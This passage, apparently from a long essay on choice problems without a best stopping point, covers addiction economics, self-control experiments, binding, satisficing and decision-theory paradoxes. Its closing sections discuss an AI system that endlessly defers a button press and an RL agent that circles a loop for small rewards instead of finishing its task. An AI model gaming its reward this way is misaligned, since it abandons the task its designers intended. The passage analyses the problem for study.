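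He concedes that the rule of never starting can be fragile, since a single lapse may lead to permanent addiction. He also cites public campaigns that make people aware of their self-control problems, since these would backfire if awareness led to addiction. This is weak support, because the existence of such campaigns doesn't show that they work.

O'Donoghue and Rabin deliberately exclude equilibria in which a person abstains only because she expects a lapse to lead to worse behaviour than the changed incentives alone would cause. They acknowledge that this selection is biased towards bad behaviour by sophisticated people. Whether it is reasonable depends on whether the drinker knows which day will be her last. If δ reflects a constant risk of death, as they suggest, she never reaches a day that she knows to be the last, so she cannot reason backward from it. The lack of a last day can therefore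 help the tempted drinker to abstain, even though it exposes the daily drinker to harm.

### The time-consistent addict

An addict need not be present-biased. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published the standard economic model of "rational addiction" in 1988. Gruber and Köszegi explain in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* that a person in this model knows the product is addictive, weighs the pleasure of using it against all the later harm, and never wants to change the plan she has made.

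Without present bias, the drinker whose pleasure is always worth 2 would never start, because a lifetime of drinking is worth −7 to her. If a divorce or a death in the family temporarily made drinking attractive enough for her to become hooked, she would continue forever, since continuing is worth −10 and abstaining −12. She would be much worse off than someone who had never become addicted, but she would not be making a mistake. She would not pay anyone to take the alcohol away, because abstaining would leave her even worse off.

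Economists have tested the model by asking whether addicts look ahead. If they do, smokers should cut down before an expected price rise, because smoking now makes smoking later more attractive. Early studies found that sales fell when prices were going to rise the following year. Gruber and Köszegi doubt this evidence because states enacted only 8 of 160 cigarette tax changes between 1973 and 1996 a year or more before they took effect.

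Gruber and Köszegi compared the dates on which states enacted tax rises with the dates on which the rises took effect. In 68 cases, the two dates were at least a month apart. Smokers might stockpile cigarettes before a rise, which could make sales misleading, so they also used birth records, which state how much each mother smoked. Consumption fell after a state announced a tax rise but before it took effect. This counts against the idea that smokers ignore the future.

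Smokers who respond to future prices may still have preferences that are inconsistent over time. A present-biased person can foresee consequences she dislikes and still smoke today. Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model, and the new model also predicted a response to future prices. They could not distinguish the two models with their data.

### Temptation without changing preferences

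Models of present bias treat a person as a series of selves who disagree. *Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) instead gives her one lasting set of preferences, which rank menus as well as outcomes. A menu is the set of options she will later choose from. A standard agent judges a menu by its best option, so adding an option never makes her worse off. But a tempted drinker may prefer the menu {x}, which offers only abstaining, to the menu {x, y}, which also offers drinking.

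Gul and Pesendorfer's main condition on such preferences, set betweenness, requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the menu combining their options is no better than A and no worse than B. This allows two kinds of temptation. If {x} is better than {x, y}, and {x, y} is exactly as good as {y}, the drinker expects to give in. If {x, y} ranks strictly between {x} and {y}, she expects to resist, but resisting leaves her worse off than if y were not on the menu.

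Together with more familiar conditions, such as transitivity and continuity, set betweenness leads to a formula for the value of a menu M:

W(M) = max [U(x) + V(x)] − max V(y),

where each maximum is over all the options in M. U(x) is the value of x if she has no alternative, and V(x) measures how tempting it is. She chooses the option with the highest sum of U and V. The cost of self-control is the difference between V for the most tempting option on the menu and V for the option she chooses.

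For example, let abstaining have U = 0 and V = 0. A drink brings pleasure of 3 and harm of 4, so it has U = −1. The drink's value on each menu then depends on how tempting it is.

| Menu | Value if the drink has V = 0.4 | Value if the drink has V = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Abstain or drink | −0.4 (she abstains) | −1 (she drinks) |
| Drink | −1 | −1 |

When the drink has V = 0.4, she abstains, but the effort of resisting lowers her utility by 0.4. In the models of present bias, an option she doesn't take causes no such loss.

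In the infinite-horizon version, each choice determines today's consumption and tomorrow's menu, and only immediate consumption is tempting. A person might therefore take a small reward today over a larger one tomorrow, but choose the larger one if both are a year away, because choosing between distant rewards requires no self-control today.

Gul and Pesendorfer also use the continuity condition to prove that δ is less than 1, because the condition requires differences between menus to matter less and less as the menus move further into the future. Temptation can therefore harm people whose preferences, unlike the daily drinker's, are continuous at infinity.

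### Harmful addiction

In *Harmful Addiction*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) model a drug that makes future temptation stronger. They call consumption compulsive if it differs from what the person would have chosen if she could have committed in advance. They call a drug addictive if consuming more of it makes her more compulsive. In their formula, a factor σ multiplies the temptation V for the drug, and σ rises with the amount consumed in the previous period.

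A simplified example shows how someone can get trapped. Let δ = 0.9, and let each drink lower a person's utility by 1, leaving temptation aside. Resisting the temptation to drink lowers her utility by 0.4 if she abstained yesterday and by 8 if she drank. If she abstained yesterday, she does best to keep abstaining, for a total of −4. If she drank yesterday, stopping would lower her utility by 8 today and 0.4 on each later day, for a total of −11.6. Drinking forever has a total of −10, so she continues. If she never had access to alcohol, her total would be 0.

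This addict would give up as much as 6.4 for a single day in a clinic where she couldn't drink, since she would leave with only the weaker temptation to resist. Gul and Pesendorfer model rehabilitation as this kind of temporary, costly commitment. For some parameter values, they find a cycle in which a person enters a clinic, consumes more in each period after leaving, and returns when her consumption peaks. The prospect of treatment encourages a final binge, because the clinic will remove the next temptation anyway.

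In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, if a ban removed alcohol completely, the sober person in the example would gain 4, although she never drinks. A tax makes drinking more expensive but leaves the temptation in place. Suppose a tax costs the addict 0.2 per drink. Drinking forever would then be worth −12 and quitting −11.6, so she would quit. The tax would stop her drinking but leave her worse off than before, when she had −10. They prove that a pure price increase always lowers welfare in their model, while a ban can raise it.

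A tax can help a present-biased drinker. If β = 0.5 and each drink brings her pleasure of 3 and later harm of 4, a tax worth 1.5 lowers the score of today's drink from 1 to −0.5. She stops drinking, which leaves her better off by 1 unit a day according to her long-run preferences. Gruber and Köszegi apply similar reasoning to smoking. They estimate that smokers do themselves about $30 of harm per pack, roughly 100 times the estimated harm to others, and calculate that even modest present bias could justify raising the tax by at least a dollar a pack.

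The two theories therefore disagree about whether smokers should welcome such a tax. Gul and Pesendorfer cite a February 2002 poll about a proposed rise of 61 cents a pack in Connecticut. Among smokers, 66% opposed it and 32% supported it, while 78% of non-smokers supported it. Most smokers evidently did not welcome the tax as a form of self-control. But we would expect the same result if they were naive about their present bias, since people who believe they are about to quit see no need for a tax to make them do so.

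### Do people pay for commitment?

A sophisticated person might pay to make her own drinking more expensive, but a naive person or Becker and Murphy's addict never would. In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) tested this with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. The men reported an average of three to nine standard drinks a day and earned about 300 rupees ($5) a day. For three weeks, they visited a study office every evening except Sunday and took a breathalyser test.

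Schilbach randomly assigned the men to three groups. One group received 90 rupees per visit, drunk or sober. Another received 120 rupees for arriving sober and 60 otherwise. The third group tried these incentives for three days, then chose each week between continuing with them and taking a fixed payment. The men made this choice separately for fixed payments of 90, 120 and 150 rupees, knowing that Schilbach would carry out one of the three choices.

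A preference for the incentives over 90 rupees proves little, since a man who is usually sober would earn more from them. But nobody could earn more than 120 rupees from the incentives, and about half the men preferred them to a guaranteed 120. About a third preferred them to a guaranteed 150, which meant giving up 30 rupees on every visit when they were sober and 90 when they weren't, or between 10% and 30% of a day's earnings.

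Demand for the incentives rose slightly, if anything, as the men gained experience, so they don't seem to have misunderstood the offer. Schilbach can't rule out that some of them wanted to please the researchers. He suggests that demand was high partly because the average participant had been drinking for more than a decade and had learned how hard his drinking was to control.

The choices also help decide between the theories. A man who turns down 150 rupees gets less money whether he drinks or not, and alcohol remains just as easy to buy. In the model from *Harmful Addiction*, this can only make him worse off, because it acts like a price increase without reducing temptation. A sophisticated present-biased man has a good reason to turn the money down, since the extra 60 rupees for sobriety may lead his later self not to drink. Gul and Pesendorfer could explain his choice only by supposing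 that a drink becomes less tempting when money depends on refusing it.

Elsewhere, people have usually been less willing to pay for commitment. According to Schilbach's review of earlier experiments, 59% of the American students in a 2015 study by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger accepted a free commitment to a work schedule, but only 9% did when it cost 25 cents. Only 11% of smokers in a study in the Philippines took up a contract to help them quit. But 86% of Kenyan dairy farmers accepted a 15% lower price for their milk in return for less frequent payments. We would expect low demand if most people are naive about their self-control, although it could also mean that they have little need for commitment.

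According to VoxDev's *Reducing alcohol abuse in rural Kenya*, economists have published very few studies of interventions that succeed in reducing drinking. ideas42's *Curbing Men’s Drinking to Prevent Intimate Partner Violence in India* describes a later pilot with 60 couples in Bangalore. The pilot drew on evidence for sobriety incentives and couples therapy, but it did not test whether men would pay for commitment.

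In Chennai, the incentives affected the timing of the men's drinking more than the amount. The share who arrived sober rose by about 13 percentage points. Most of the men who responded started drinking later in the day, so overall consumption fell by only about 0.3 standard drinks a day, a drop that could have been due to chance. Schilbach found no clear effect on their work or earnings.

But their savings rose by more than half. Each man could put money in a box at the office and receive a bonus of 10% or 20% at the end of the study. Schilbach also barred a random half of the men from withdrawing their savings early. This restriction increased saving among men without sobriety incentives but did not increase it further among men with them. Sobriety seemed to substitute for the restriction, which suggests that alcohol itself makes people more present-biased.

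If drinking lowers β, the weight a drinker gives to tomorrow's harm, one drink can create the temptation to have another. Suppose her β is 0.8 when she is sober and 0.5 after one drink, and each drink brings pleasure of 3 now and harm of 4 tomorrow. When sober, she values a drink at 3 − 0.8 × 4 = −0.2 and refuses it. If a friend talks her into one, she values the next at 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 and orders it.

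## What should an agent do when no stopping point is best?

The daily drinker has no best plan. Useful advice would still have to make her stop after finitely many drinks, even though one more would always improve her life. What she should do depends partly on whether she decides about all her drinks at once or about each day's drink separately.

### Binding

Suppose the drinker can commit irrevocably now to a plan for all her later choices. She then makes a single decision, which is a choice among plans. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that the dominance argument for taking every drink fails here. Adding a drink improves any plan that lacks it, but this doesn't oblige her to choose a plan that includes it. If it did, she would have to choose the plan with every drink, which is worse than having none. In their view, rationality does not require an agent to choose her dominant options when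 she has infinitely many.

The agent should therefore bind herself to a finite plan, but nothing determines which one. If utility has a ceiling, Arntzenius and colleagues offer the vague guideline of picking a large number. If it has no ceiling, they think one can only rank the choices. For example, asking God for two years of life is better than asking for one and worse than asking for three.

An agent who cannot bind herself is in a worse position. The drinker might plan to stop after a million drinks, but the next day she can reconsider, and another drink would still increase her utility. If she is sure today's choice has no influence on her later ones, she has no reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that in this case rationality requires Eve to take each piece of Satan's apple, and so to get herself expelled from the Garden.

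To make this easier to accept, they hand Eve's decisions to an endless series of advisors. Each advisor sits in a separate cubicle, decides about one piece, and cares only about Eve. Advisor 37 knows that he can't affect what the others do, so he should take his piece, and the same is true of every other advisor.

Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that the self-torturer's whole pattern of choices is irrational even if no single choice is, and one could say the same of Eve. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this view because people face particular decisions at particular times, and a rule about the whole pattern would give them no motive to make any of those decisions differently. They conclude that Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational. Binding has long been recommended to people like Ulysses, who expected the Sirens to distort his values, but Eve needs it even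 though her values never change.

They also consider Fred, who wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. If Fred can form an intention that makes him more likely to keep saying "1", they think he is irrational not to form it. Such an intention is weaker than binding. The drinker could likewise resolve to stop after a certain number of drinks, but she would then give up a drink she would be better off having, whereas Fred loses nothing by keeping to his intention.

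Binding can help even an agent who makes only two choices. Arntzenius and colleagues return to their two lottery tickets, each of which is worth more on average than whatever value the other turns out to have. A player learns the value of ticket A and may pay a cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. She then forgets the value of A, learns the value of B, and may pay a cent to receive the value of A minus the value of B. Each payment has a positive expected gain, but the two transfers cancel out, so a player who pays both times is certain to lose two cents. She could avoid this loss by binding herself in advance to refuse both offers.

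### Is the inability to bind a good excuse?

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the assumption behind this defence the Binding Principle. According to the principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham argues that anyone who accepts the principle here must also accept it in other disputes, where it has surprising effects.

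One of these disputes concerns Newcomb's problem. A nearly perfect predictor puts a million dollars in a box if she expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects you to also take a second box, which always contains a thousand dollars. Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it would cause, so it recommends taking both boxes, since their contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theory also counts what an act would be evidence of, so it recommends taking only the first. People who take one box tend to end up richer, which seems to support evidential decision theory.

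Defenders of causal decision theory reply with cases in which its followers end up richer. In one of Arntzenius's cases, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential decision theorist who is told she will win prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and if told she will lose, she prefers losing $1 to losing $2. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A causal decision theorist always bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7.

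The Binding Principle makes this reply ineffective. An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before hearing any predictions, so her losses would not count against her theory. A causal decision theorist cannot excuse his losses in Newcomb's problem this way if the predictor made her prediction before he was born. Arntzenius and colleagues accept causal decision theory, so their defence of Eve weakens their own side in the older dispute with evidential decision theory.

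The Binding Principle also permits some odd behaviour. Meacham describes a man in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo. Death is waiting for him in whichever city she predicted he would choose. He has five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside, and either city is an hour away. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns around. If he follows causal decision theory, he walks back and forth for about four hours, hungry and thirsty, before hurrying to the nearer city. He would not do this if he could bind himself, so by the Binding Principle his pacing is no objection to the theory.

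Meacham thinks it is clearly an objection to a theory that its advice harms an agent who can't bind herself. An agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. Eve would be safe if she had those options, but that doesn't improve a theory's advice to her when she lacks them. Meacham accepts a weaker excuse, which covers harm that no theory could avoid without binding. That excuse doesn't help here, because some theories keep Eve in the Garden even if she can't bind herself.

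Arntzenius and colleagues could answer that, under those theories, Eve avoids ruin only by refusing a piece she knows she would do better to take. Advisor 37 would have to refuse his piece even though refusing would save nobody. The disagreement is therefore about how to judge a decision theory. Eve's ruin is bad luck if we judge a theory by whether each choice it recommends is the best one available at the time, but a serious defect if we judge it by how well an agent who always follows it can expect to do.

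### Choosing whole plans

Meacham describes one theory that saves Eve, called "cohesive decision theory". Under this theory, an agent ranks complete strategies by the beliefs and values she started with, then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do, without needing the power to bind herself. If no strategy is best, Meacham allows her to choose one that comes within a tiny margin of the upper limit on utility, or above some very high level if there is no limit.

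A drawback of judging strategies this way is that it assumes the agent will follow the strategy she chooses. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but believes she will probably start drinking if she goes there. Going to the bar and staying sober is a better strategy than staying at home, so by cohesive decision theory she should go, whereas an ordinary decision theorist would tell her to stay at home.

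An agent who compares whole strategies can still come to harm if she uses the comparison to choose one act at a time. Rubio (2017) discusses such a rule in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, taking it from Bartha and colleagues. The rule forbids an act if some other available act belongs to a strategy that is better than every strategy that includes the first act. For the drinker, this rule has the same effect as never giving up attainable value, so it requires her to drink every day.

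Meacham notes that cohesive decision theory permits Eve to stop at some point but doesn't require her to. On every day, some acceptable strategy includes a drink, so the drinker could keep switching strategies and never stop. Theories by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen can require an agent to keep to a plan she has already made. To be sure of avoiding harm, the drinker needs a rule like that as well as a good way to rank strategies.

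*Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* suggests that real agents don't have infinitely many plans to choose from. Suppose Donald has an hour to think about God's offer of days in Heaven in return for days in Hell. He can consider only finitely many policies in that time, such as accepting a hundred deals, refusing them all, or stopping when he loses count. He can estimate how he would do under each, including the risk that he would never stop, and choose the best.

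This makes the choice finite, but the best policy then depends on the limits of Donald's mind. With more memory, he could track a larger number and do better. Even with a fixed memory, there is no general method for finding the longest time he can wait and still be sure to stop. A commenter objects that limits on memory or computing power only avoid the real problem, since an agent without them would still have no best policy. That is correct, but an agent with limits can still use the advice.

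### Settling for enough

An agent who satisfices accepts an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. This works well for the drinker if she chooses a whole plan. If she stops after N days, she falls short of the ceiling of 1 by only 1/2^N, so for any loss above zero that she will accept, some finite plan is good enough. If she will accept a loss of 0.01, seven drinks are enough, since 1/2^7 is about 0.008.

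Settling for a result that is nearly the best works less well if an agent judges one act at a time. Peter Vallentyne's "Infinity in ethics" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) makes this point. At time 1, an agent can produce one unit of value or postpone. If she postpones, she can produce two units at time 2 or postpone again, and so on. The series ends once she produces anything. An agent who always wants the best result, or nearly the best, will postpone forever and produce nothing.

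Suppose instead that ten units are good enough. From time 10 on, the agent may produce value and finish, but she may also postpone, because postponing leaves her able to produce even more. Since this is always true, she can postpone forever without ever violating her standard. Vallentyne thinks that probably the only way to avoid this is to apply the standard to strategies. The strategy of always postponing produces nothing, so it is not good enough. The question is then why an act's rightness should depend on the results of following a strategy and not on the act's own results.

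A good plan doesn't help if the agent keeps replacing it. After seven drinks, the drinker could adopt a new plan to have seven more, then another. She can prevent this by applying her tolerance again and changing plans only if she would gain more than 0.01. After seven drinks she has 127/128, so no new plan could gain her more than 1/128, and she keeps the old one. This rule doesn't protect the owner of the doubling box. After seven days the box holds 128 units, and waiting one more day would gain her another 128. The longer she waits, the more she would gain by changing her plan, so any fixed tolerance eventually becomes too small to stop her.

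Settling for less also faces a philosophical objection. John Pollock, who invented the EverBetter Wine, suggested that any option is permissible when every option has a better one. Roy Sorensen replied that adding infinitely many options to a choice does not make taking $1 as rational as taking $2. Kowalczyk develops this reply using the economist Amartya Sen's property α, the principle that if an agent may choose an option from a set, she may also choose it from any subset that contains it.

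Suppose the drinker may choose the ten-drink plan from all her plans. By property α, she may also choose it when the only alternative is the eleven-drink plan. But the eleven-drink plan is better, so it seems she may not. The same reasoning excludes every other finite plan, and the endless plans are worse still. She can respond in three ways. First, she can reject property α and settle for a good enough plan only when no plan is best, as Meacham proposes. Second, she can always settle for a good enough plan, even if that sometimes means choosing the worse of two plans. Third, she can accept that no choice is permissible. Kowalczyk favours this third view for choices such as naming any sum of money, and calls such choices rational dilemmas.

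Calling the choice a dilemma acknowledges that every plan is open to criticism, but it gives the drinker no reason to prefer ten drinks to an endless supply. Rejecting property α seems less objectionable. Ten drinks is a poor choice when the only alternative is eleven, because the drinker could easily choose the best plan. It is easier to excuse when she has to stop somewhere and one more drink would have been better wherever she stopped.

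Rubio looks for weaker principles that still rule out some options. One, No Worst, forbids an option that every other available option dominates. If the drinker's only options are to quit on some day or never to quit, No Worst correctly forbids never quitting. It doesn't help with her full set of plans, because the endless plans have utilities that come arbitrarily close to −2 without reaching it, so she has no worst plan either.

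Rubio's own example is God's choice of which world to create when for every possible world there is a better one. If God cannot do anything impermissible, forbidding the worst option removes it from God's options. The next option then becomes the worst and is removed too, and so on until no world is left. The drinker's options don't shrink in this way, because she can still choose a plan that she ought not to choose.

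### Leaving the decision to chance

An agent who can't find a reason to stop on any particular day might let a coin decide. The owner of the doubling box could toss one each day, opening the box if it lands heads and waiting if it lands tails. She then opens it after n days with probability 1/2^(n+1). It contains 2^n units on that day, so each day adds 1/2 to the expected value:

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + ... = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + ...

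This sum grows without limit. The probability that she waits forever is 0, and she waits only one day on average. A St. Petersburg gamble has an infinite expected value because its sum also grows without limit, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that some people prefer to say that such a sum approaches infinity.

More generally, suppose an agent continues each day with probability p. The table compares the doubling box with the daily drinker, who has a drink each time she continues and otherwise quits for good.

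| Chance of continuing each day | Average number of days before stopping | Expected value of the doubling box | Expected utility of the drinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Infinite | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 9 | Infinite | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 99 | Infinite | 0.98 |

Random stopping solves the problem of waiting forever, and it gives the owner of the box a higher expected value than any fixed opening day. But the result is usually modest. With a fair coin, she gets one unit half the time, and her chance of getting at least a thousand is 1 in 1,024.

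There is also no best way to randomize. Waiting one day before she starts tossing the coin would double what she gets for every possible series of tosses. One commenter on *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* proposes a similar method for naming a number to a being who will grant that much utility. The chooser writes a 1, tosses a coin until it lands tails, and adds a 0 for each head. The expected value is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 10 + 1/8 × 100 + ..., which is infinite. The post's author replies that adding 1 to the result would always be better.

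The commenter then objects that if there is any chance that some being will one day run such a lottery for the agent anyway, her expected utility is already infinite whatever she does, so infinite expected value gives her no reason to act. The author answers that some infinite prospects are still better than others, as when a dollar is added to every prize in a St. Petersburg gamble. Someone who accepts this answer must compare the prospects by something other than their expected values.

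A coin flip also can't commit the owner of the box to stopping. When the coin lands heads, she knows how much is inside and that waiting would double it, so she has a reason to ignore the coin, and she can do so if she was free to ignore her earlier plans.

The drinker gains nothing from randomizing, because her utility has a ceiling. If she continues with probability 0.9 at each step, she has nine drinks on average and an expected utility of 0.82, while stopping after exactly three drinks would give her 0.875.

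### Predicting one's own choices

Another approach, deliberational dynamics, treats a decision as something that develops while the agent thinks about it. She starts with a probability for each act she might choose. She then works out which acts look better than her present state of indecision (the status quo), makes them more probable, and calculates again. The basic requirement in *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993) is that the rule for revising these probabilities "seeks the good", meaning that it makes an act more probable only when the act is better than the status quo, and raises the total probability of all such acts.

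An equilibrium is a state that deliberation no longer changes. Pacuit says in *Models of Strategic Reasoning* that, if we ignore the time and effort that thinking takes, a decision maker can decide only on an act that is an equilibrium of her deliberation. The idea seems promising for Eve because what she expects to do later can affect what she should do now.

Bartha and colleagues apply it to a simpler version of Eve's problem, in which she gets no more pieces after she refuses one and leaves the Garden only if she takes them all. Taking a piece then benefits her unless she goes on to take all the rest, which would be a disaster. Suppose each piece is half as large as the one before, and Eve initially thinks she has a 90% chance of taking each piece she reaches. Her chance of taking the next hundred pieces is then about 1 in 38,000, and her chance of taking them all is 0. Taking each piece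 therefore looks better than refusing it, so she raises her probability of taking each one.

Under the rule that Bartha and colleagues use, she changes the probabilities for distant pieces only slightly, because those pieces are tiny. Her chance of taking every piece is therefore still 0 after any finite number of rounds of thinking, so each round seems safe and she raises the probabilities again. Her probability of taking each piece approaches 100%, and in the limit she is certain to take the whole apple.

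Bartha and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, each of these probabilities is either 0 or 1. Eve might be certain that she will take the first 99 pieces and refuse the hundredth. This does not make piece 100 a good place to stop, because if she would also refuse piece 101, she would do better to take piece 100 first. The rule multiplies probabilities, so her probability of taking piece 100 stays at 0 and she doesn't change her mind. If she would take all the pieces after piece 100, she is right to refuse it. But if she had even a 1% chance of refusing each later piece, she would be certain to stop eventually, and taking piece 100 would look better again.

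Deliberation helps the drinker even less, because each drink raises her utility whatever she does on other days. If her choices do not influence one another, each round of deliberation makes every drink more probable.

Bartha and colleagues also examine how an agent's past choices can be evidence about her later ones. Suppose the drinker drinks every day until she quits for good. She thinks there is a 1% chance that she will never quit. If she does quit, she thinks she will have one drink with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. Each drink is evidence that she may never quit.

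If she takes a fourth drink, there is a 7.5% chance that she will go on drinking forever. Multiplying that chance by the harm gives an expected loss of about 0.14, while the pleasure she can expect if she eventually quits is worth only about 0.08. She should therefore quit after three drinks.

If the drinker can predict that she will quit after three drinks, she should no longer think that she might go on forever. But that possibility was her only reason to quit, so the fourth drink looks good again. The argument therefore gives her a reason to stop only if she cannot perfectly predict how she will respond to it.

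### When no series of choices can be right throughout

Bacon (2011), in *A paradox for supertask decision makers*, argues that an agent can sometimes make any single choice in an infinite series rationally, but not all of them. One of his cases uses a rule modelled on a paradox by the philosopher Stephen Yablo.

A simple rule shows the difficulty. Suppose an agent can press a button one hour after noon, half an hour after, a quarter of an hour after, and so on. There is no first occasion, because infinitely many others come before each one. On each occasion, she gets a dollar if she presses the button for the first time, or if she has pressed it before and doesn't press it now.

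Whatever she has done so far, exactly one of her two options earns the dollar, but she cannot earn it every time. If she never presses the button, she never earns anything. If she earns the dollar by pressing it on some occasion, she had never pressed it before, so on the previous occasion she left an unpressed button alone and earned nothing.

Bacon concludes that rationality can require an agent to act in a certain way at each point taken individually without requiring her to do so at all of them. Arntzenius and colleagues infer from the claim that Eve must take each piece that she must take all of them. If Bacon is right, that inference needs further support. One could then say that the drinker ought to have today's drink, whichever day it is, but deny that she ought to drink every day.

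The drinker's case still differs from Bacon's. Nobody can make the right choice on every occasion in his series, but the drinker can easily take every drink, and she is harmed if she does. Denying that she ought to drink every day therefore avoids an embarrassing conclusion but doesn't show her which drink to refuse.

### The procrastination paradox

In the cases so far, the agent expects to gain by carrying on. But an agent that trusts its later self too much can put off a task forever even when it gains nothing by waiting. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox, and the researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares analysed it in work on AI systems that replace themselves with new versions.

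In one example, an AI system's only goal is that a button eventually gets pressed, no matter when. Each day the system can press the button or leave the task to its successor, which may be a new version or the same system a day later. Each version acts only if it can prove that its action will lead to the button being pressed.

The first version can reason that its successor will act only if the successor can prove that the action leads to the goal, and that whatever the successor proves is true. It concludes that if it leaves the button alone, someone will eventually press it. This counts as a proof that leaving the button alone is acceptable, so the first version leaves it. Every later version has the same reason to leave it, so nobody ever presses the button.

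If reaching the goal is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, pressing the button on any day, however late, gives 1, but never pressing it gives 0, so the value again drops at infinity. Unlike the owner of the doubling box, the system has infinitely many best plans, since it can press the button on any day. It fails because it accepts a false proof that someone else will press it.

The step that fails is the claim that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, strictly limits such claims. It shows that if a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if this theory proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that fully trusted its own proofs could therefore prove anything, including that leaving the button alone gets it pressed.

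A system without such trust has the opposite problem. It cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does, because it cannot establish that the successor's proofs are reliable. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle. It would prevent a system from making even obviously safe changes to itself.

An endless series of different theories, each of which proves that the next is sound, avoids only one of the two problems. No theory has to prove its own soundness, but the system can still procrastinate, because each version can leave the button for the next one to press. If every version does this, the button is never pressed, even though each version has proved that it will be, so the theories cannot all be sound.

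A finite series of versions works better. The first version gets level 100, the second gets level 99, and so on, and each version trusts only proofs from lower levels. The version at level 0 has no lower level to trust, so it has to press the button if no earlier version has. But this limits how often the system can replace itself, and each version has to use a weaker theory than the one before, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

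Another fix is to add a deadline. Each version may leave the button alone only if it can prove that someone will press it within a stated number of days. If each successor inherits the same deadline, no version can postpone the press beyond it. But someone has to choose the deadline, which is easy if all dates are equally good but brings back the original problem if later is always better. Fallenstein and Soares regard the solutions they discuss as partial.

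The same problem does not arise when the goal is to prevent a certain disaster from ever happening, because any failure happens on a particular day, and the version of the agent in charge that day has made a mistake. With the button, as with the penalty for drinking every day, the failure does not happen on any particular day.

### Does being exploited show that an agent is irrational?

Philosophers often use a Dutch book to show that someone's beliefs or values are irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that a Dutch book made of infinitely many bets doesn't show this. In one of their examples, God chooses one of infinitely many planets, and the archangel Gabriel thinks that each planet has the same infinitesimal chance of being chosen, smaller than any ordinary positive number. For each n, Satan offers him a bet that costs $2 if God chooses planet n and pays $1/2^n if God doesn't.

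Every bet looks good to Gabriel because he is almost certain to win an ordinary sum. But if he accepts them all, he must lose exactly one, which costs him $2, and his gains from all the others total less than $1. One could conclude that nobody should spread their confidence equally over infinitely many planets.

Arntzenius and colleagues reply that this conclusion depends on a version of the Deal Agglomeration Principle for bets. Since the original principle fails for infinite packages such as Eve's, they see no reason to expect the version for bets to hold. Gabriel can therefore consistently judge each bet favourable and the whole package disastrous. If he can choose his bets all at once, he should accept a large finite number of them.

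This reply doesn't cover every kind of exploitation, because in some infinite problems an agent can be exploited in only two moves. Kowalczyk imagines someone who may choose any finite number of days in Paradise. After she chooses, she can pay a small price for one more day. She prefers the extra day, so she pays. Whatever number she chose, she could have had the extra day for nothing by choosing the higher number at the start.

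The drinker can be exploited in the same way if she can commit to a plan. Suppose she commits to ten drinks, and someone then offers her an eleventh for a fee of 1/4,096. The drink is worth twice that, so she accepts, although she could have committed to eleven drinks for free. The same thing happens after any other finite plan. If she commits to drinking every day, she will pay even more to get out of that commitment.

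Kowalczyk thinks the argument proves too much in the case of Paradise, because it implies that always preferring more days of happiness to fewer is irrational. He blames the assumption that the agent can make a permissible choice from a set with no upper end. He gives the argument more weight when the set of options is compact, as the drinker's set of histories is, and thinks it then supports his requirement that a series of improvements must not approach something worse than its starting point. But the argument still assumes that every compact set contains a permissible option. Someone who thinks the drinker's preferences are reasonable can reject this too, because her set of histories is compact but has no best member.

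The size and source of the loss also matter. Alex, who pays a dollar each time he trades his computer, can keep trading in a cycle until he has no money left, and he would have done better to keep his first computer. The drinker who pays for an eleventh drink ends up better off than she was with ten. Her only mistake was to choose ten, and the same objection applies to any other number.

An agent who drinks forever and ends with −1 is harder to excuse. If she could have bound herself to a finite plan, Arntzenius and colleagues would agree with Meacham that she should have. They disagree about an agent who could only choose one drink at a time. Her loss doesn't settle the disagreement, because both sides already accept that she would lose.

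## When does a long-running AI agent's reward have this flaw?

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. If the rewards stay within fixed limits and the system discounts them at a fixed rate, its total reward is continuous at infinity, so it can't have exactly the drinker's problem. A system can have that problem if its goal has no deadline, as with the button that some version of the system must eventually press.

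A long-running agent can also do harm for more ordinary reasons. A longer horizon can make a useless plan earn more than the plan the agent's designers wanted, or the reward can leave out damage that builds up as the agent works. Both are cases of reward misspecification, a gap between the reward an AI system is trained or told to pursue and what its designers want.

### When circling pays more than finishing

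Suppose an agent can finish its task now, which pays 10 at once and ends the episode. Or it can go around a loop that takes five steps and pays 1 at the end of each lap. The designers added the small payment as encouragement and care only about the finished task. With a discount factor γ, circling forever is worth

γ^5 + γ^10 + γ^15 + ... = γ^5/(1 − γ^5).

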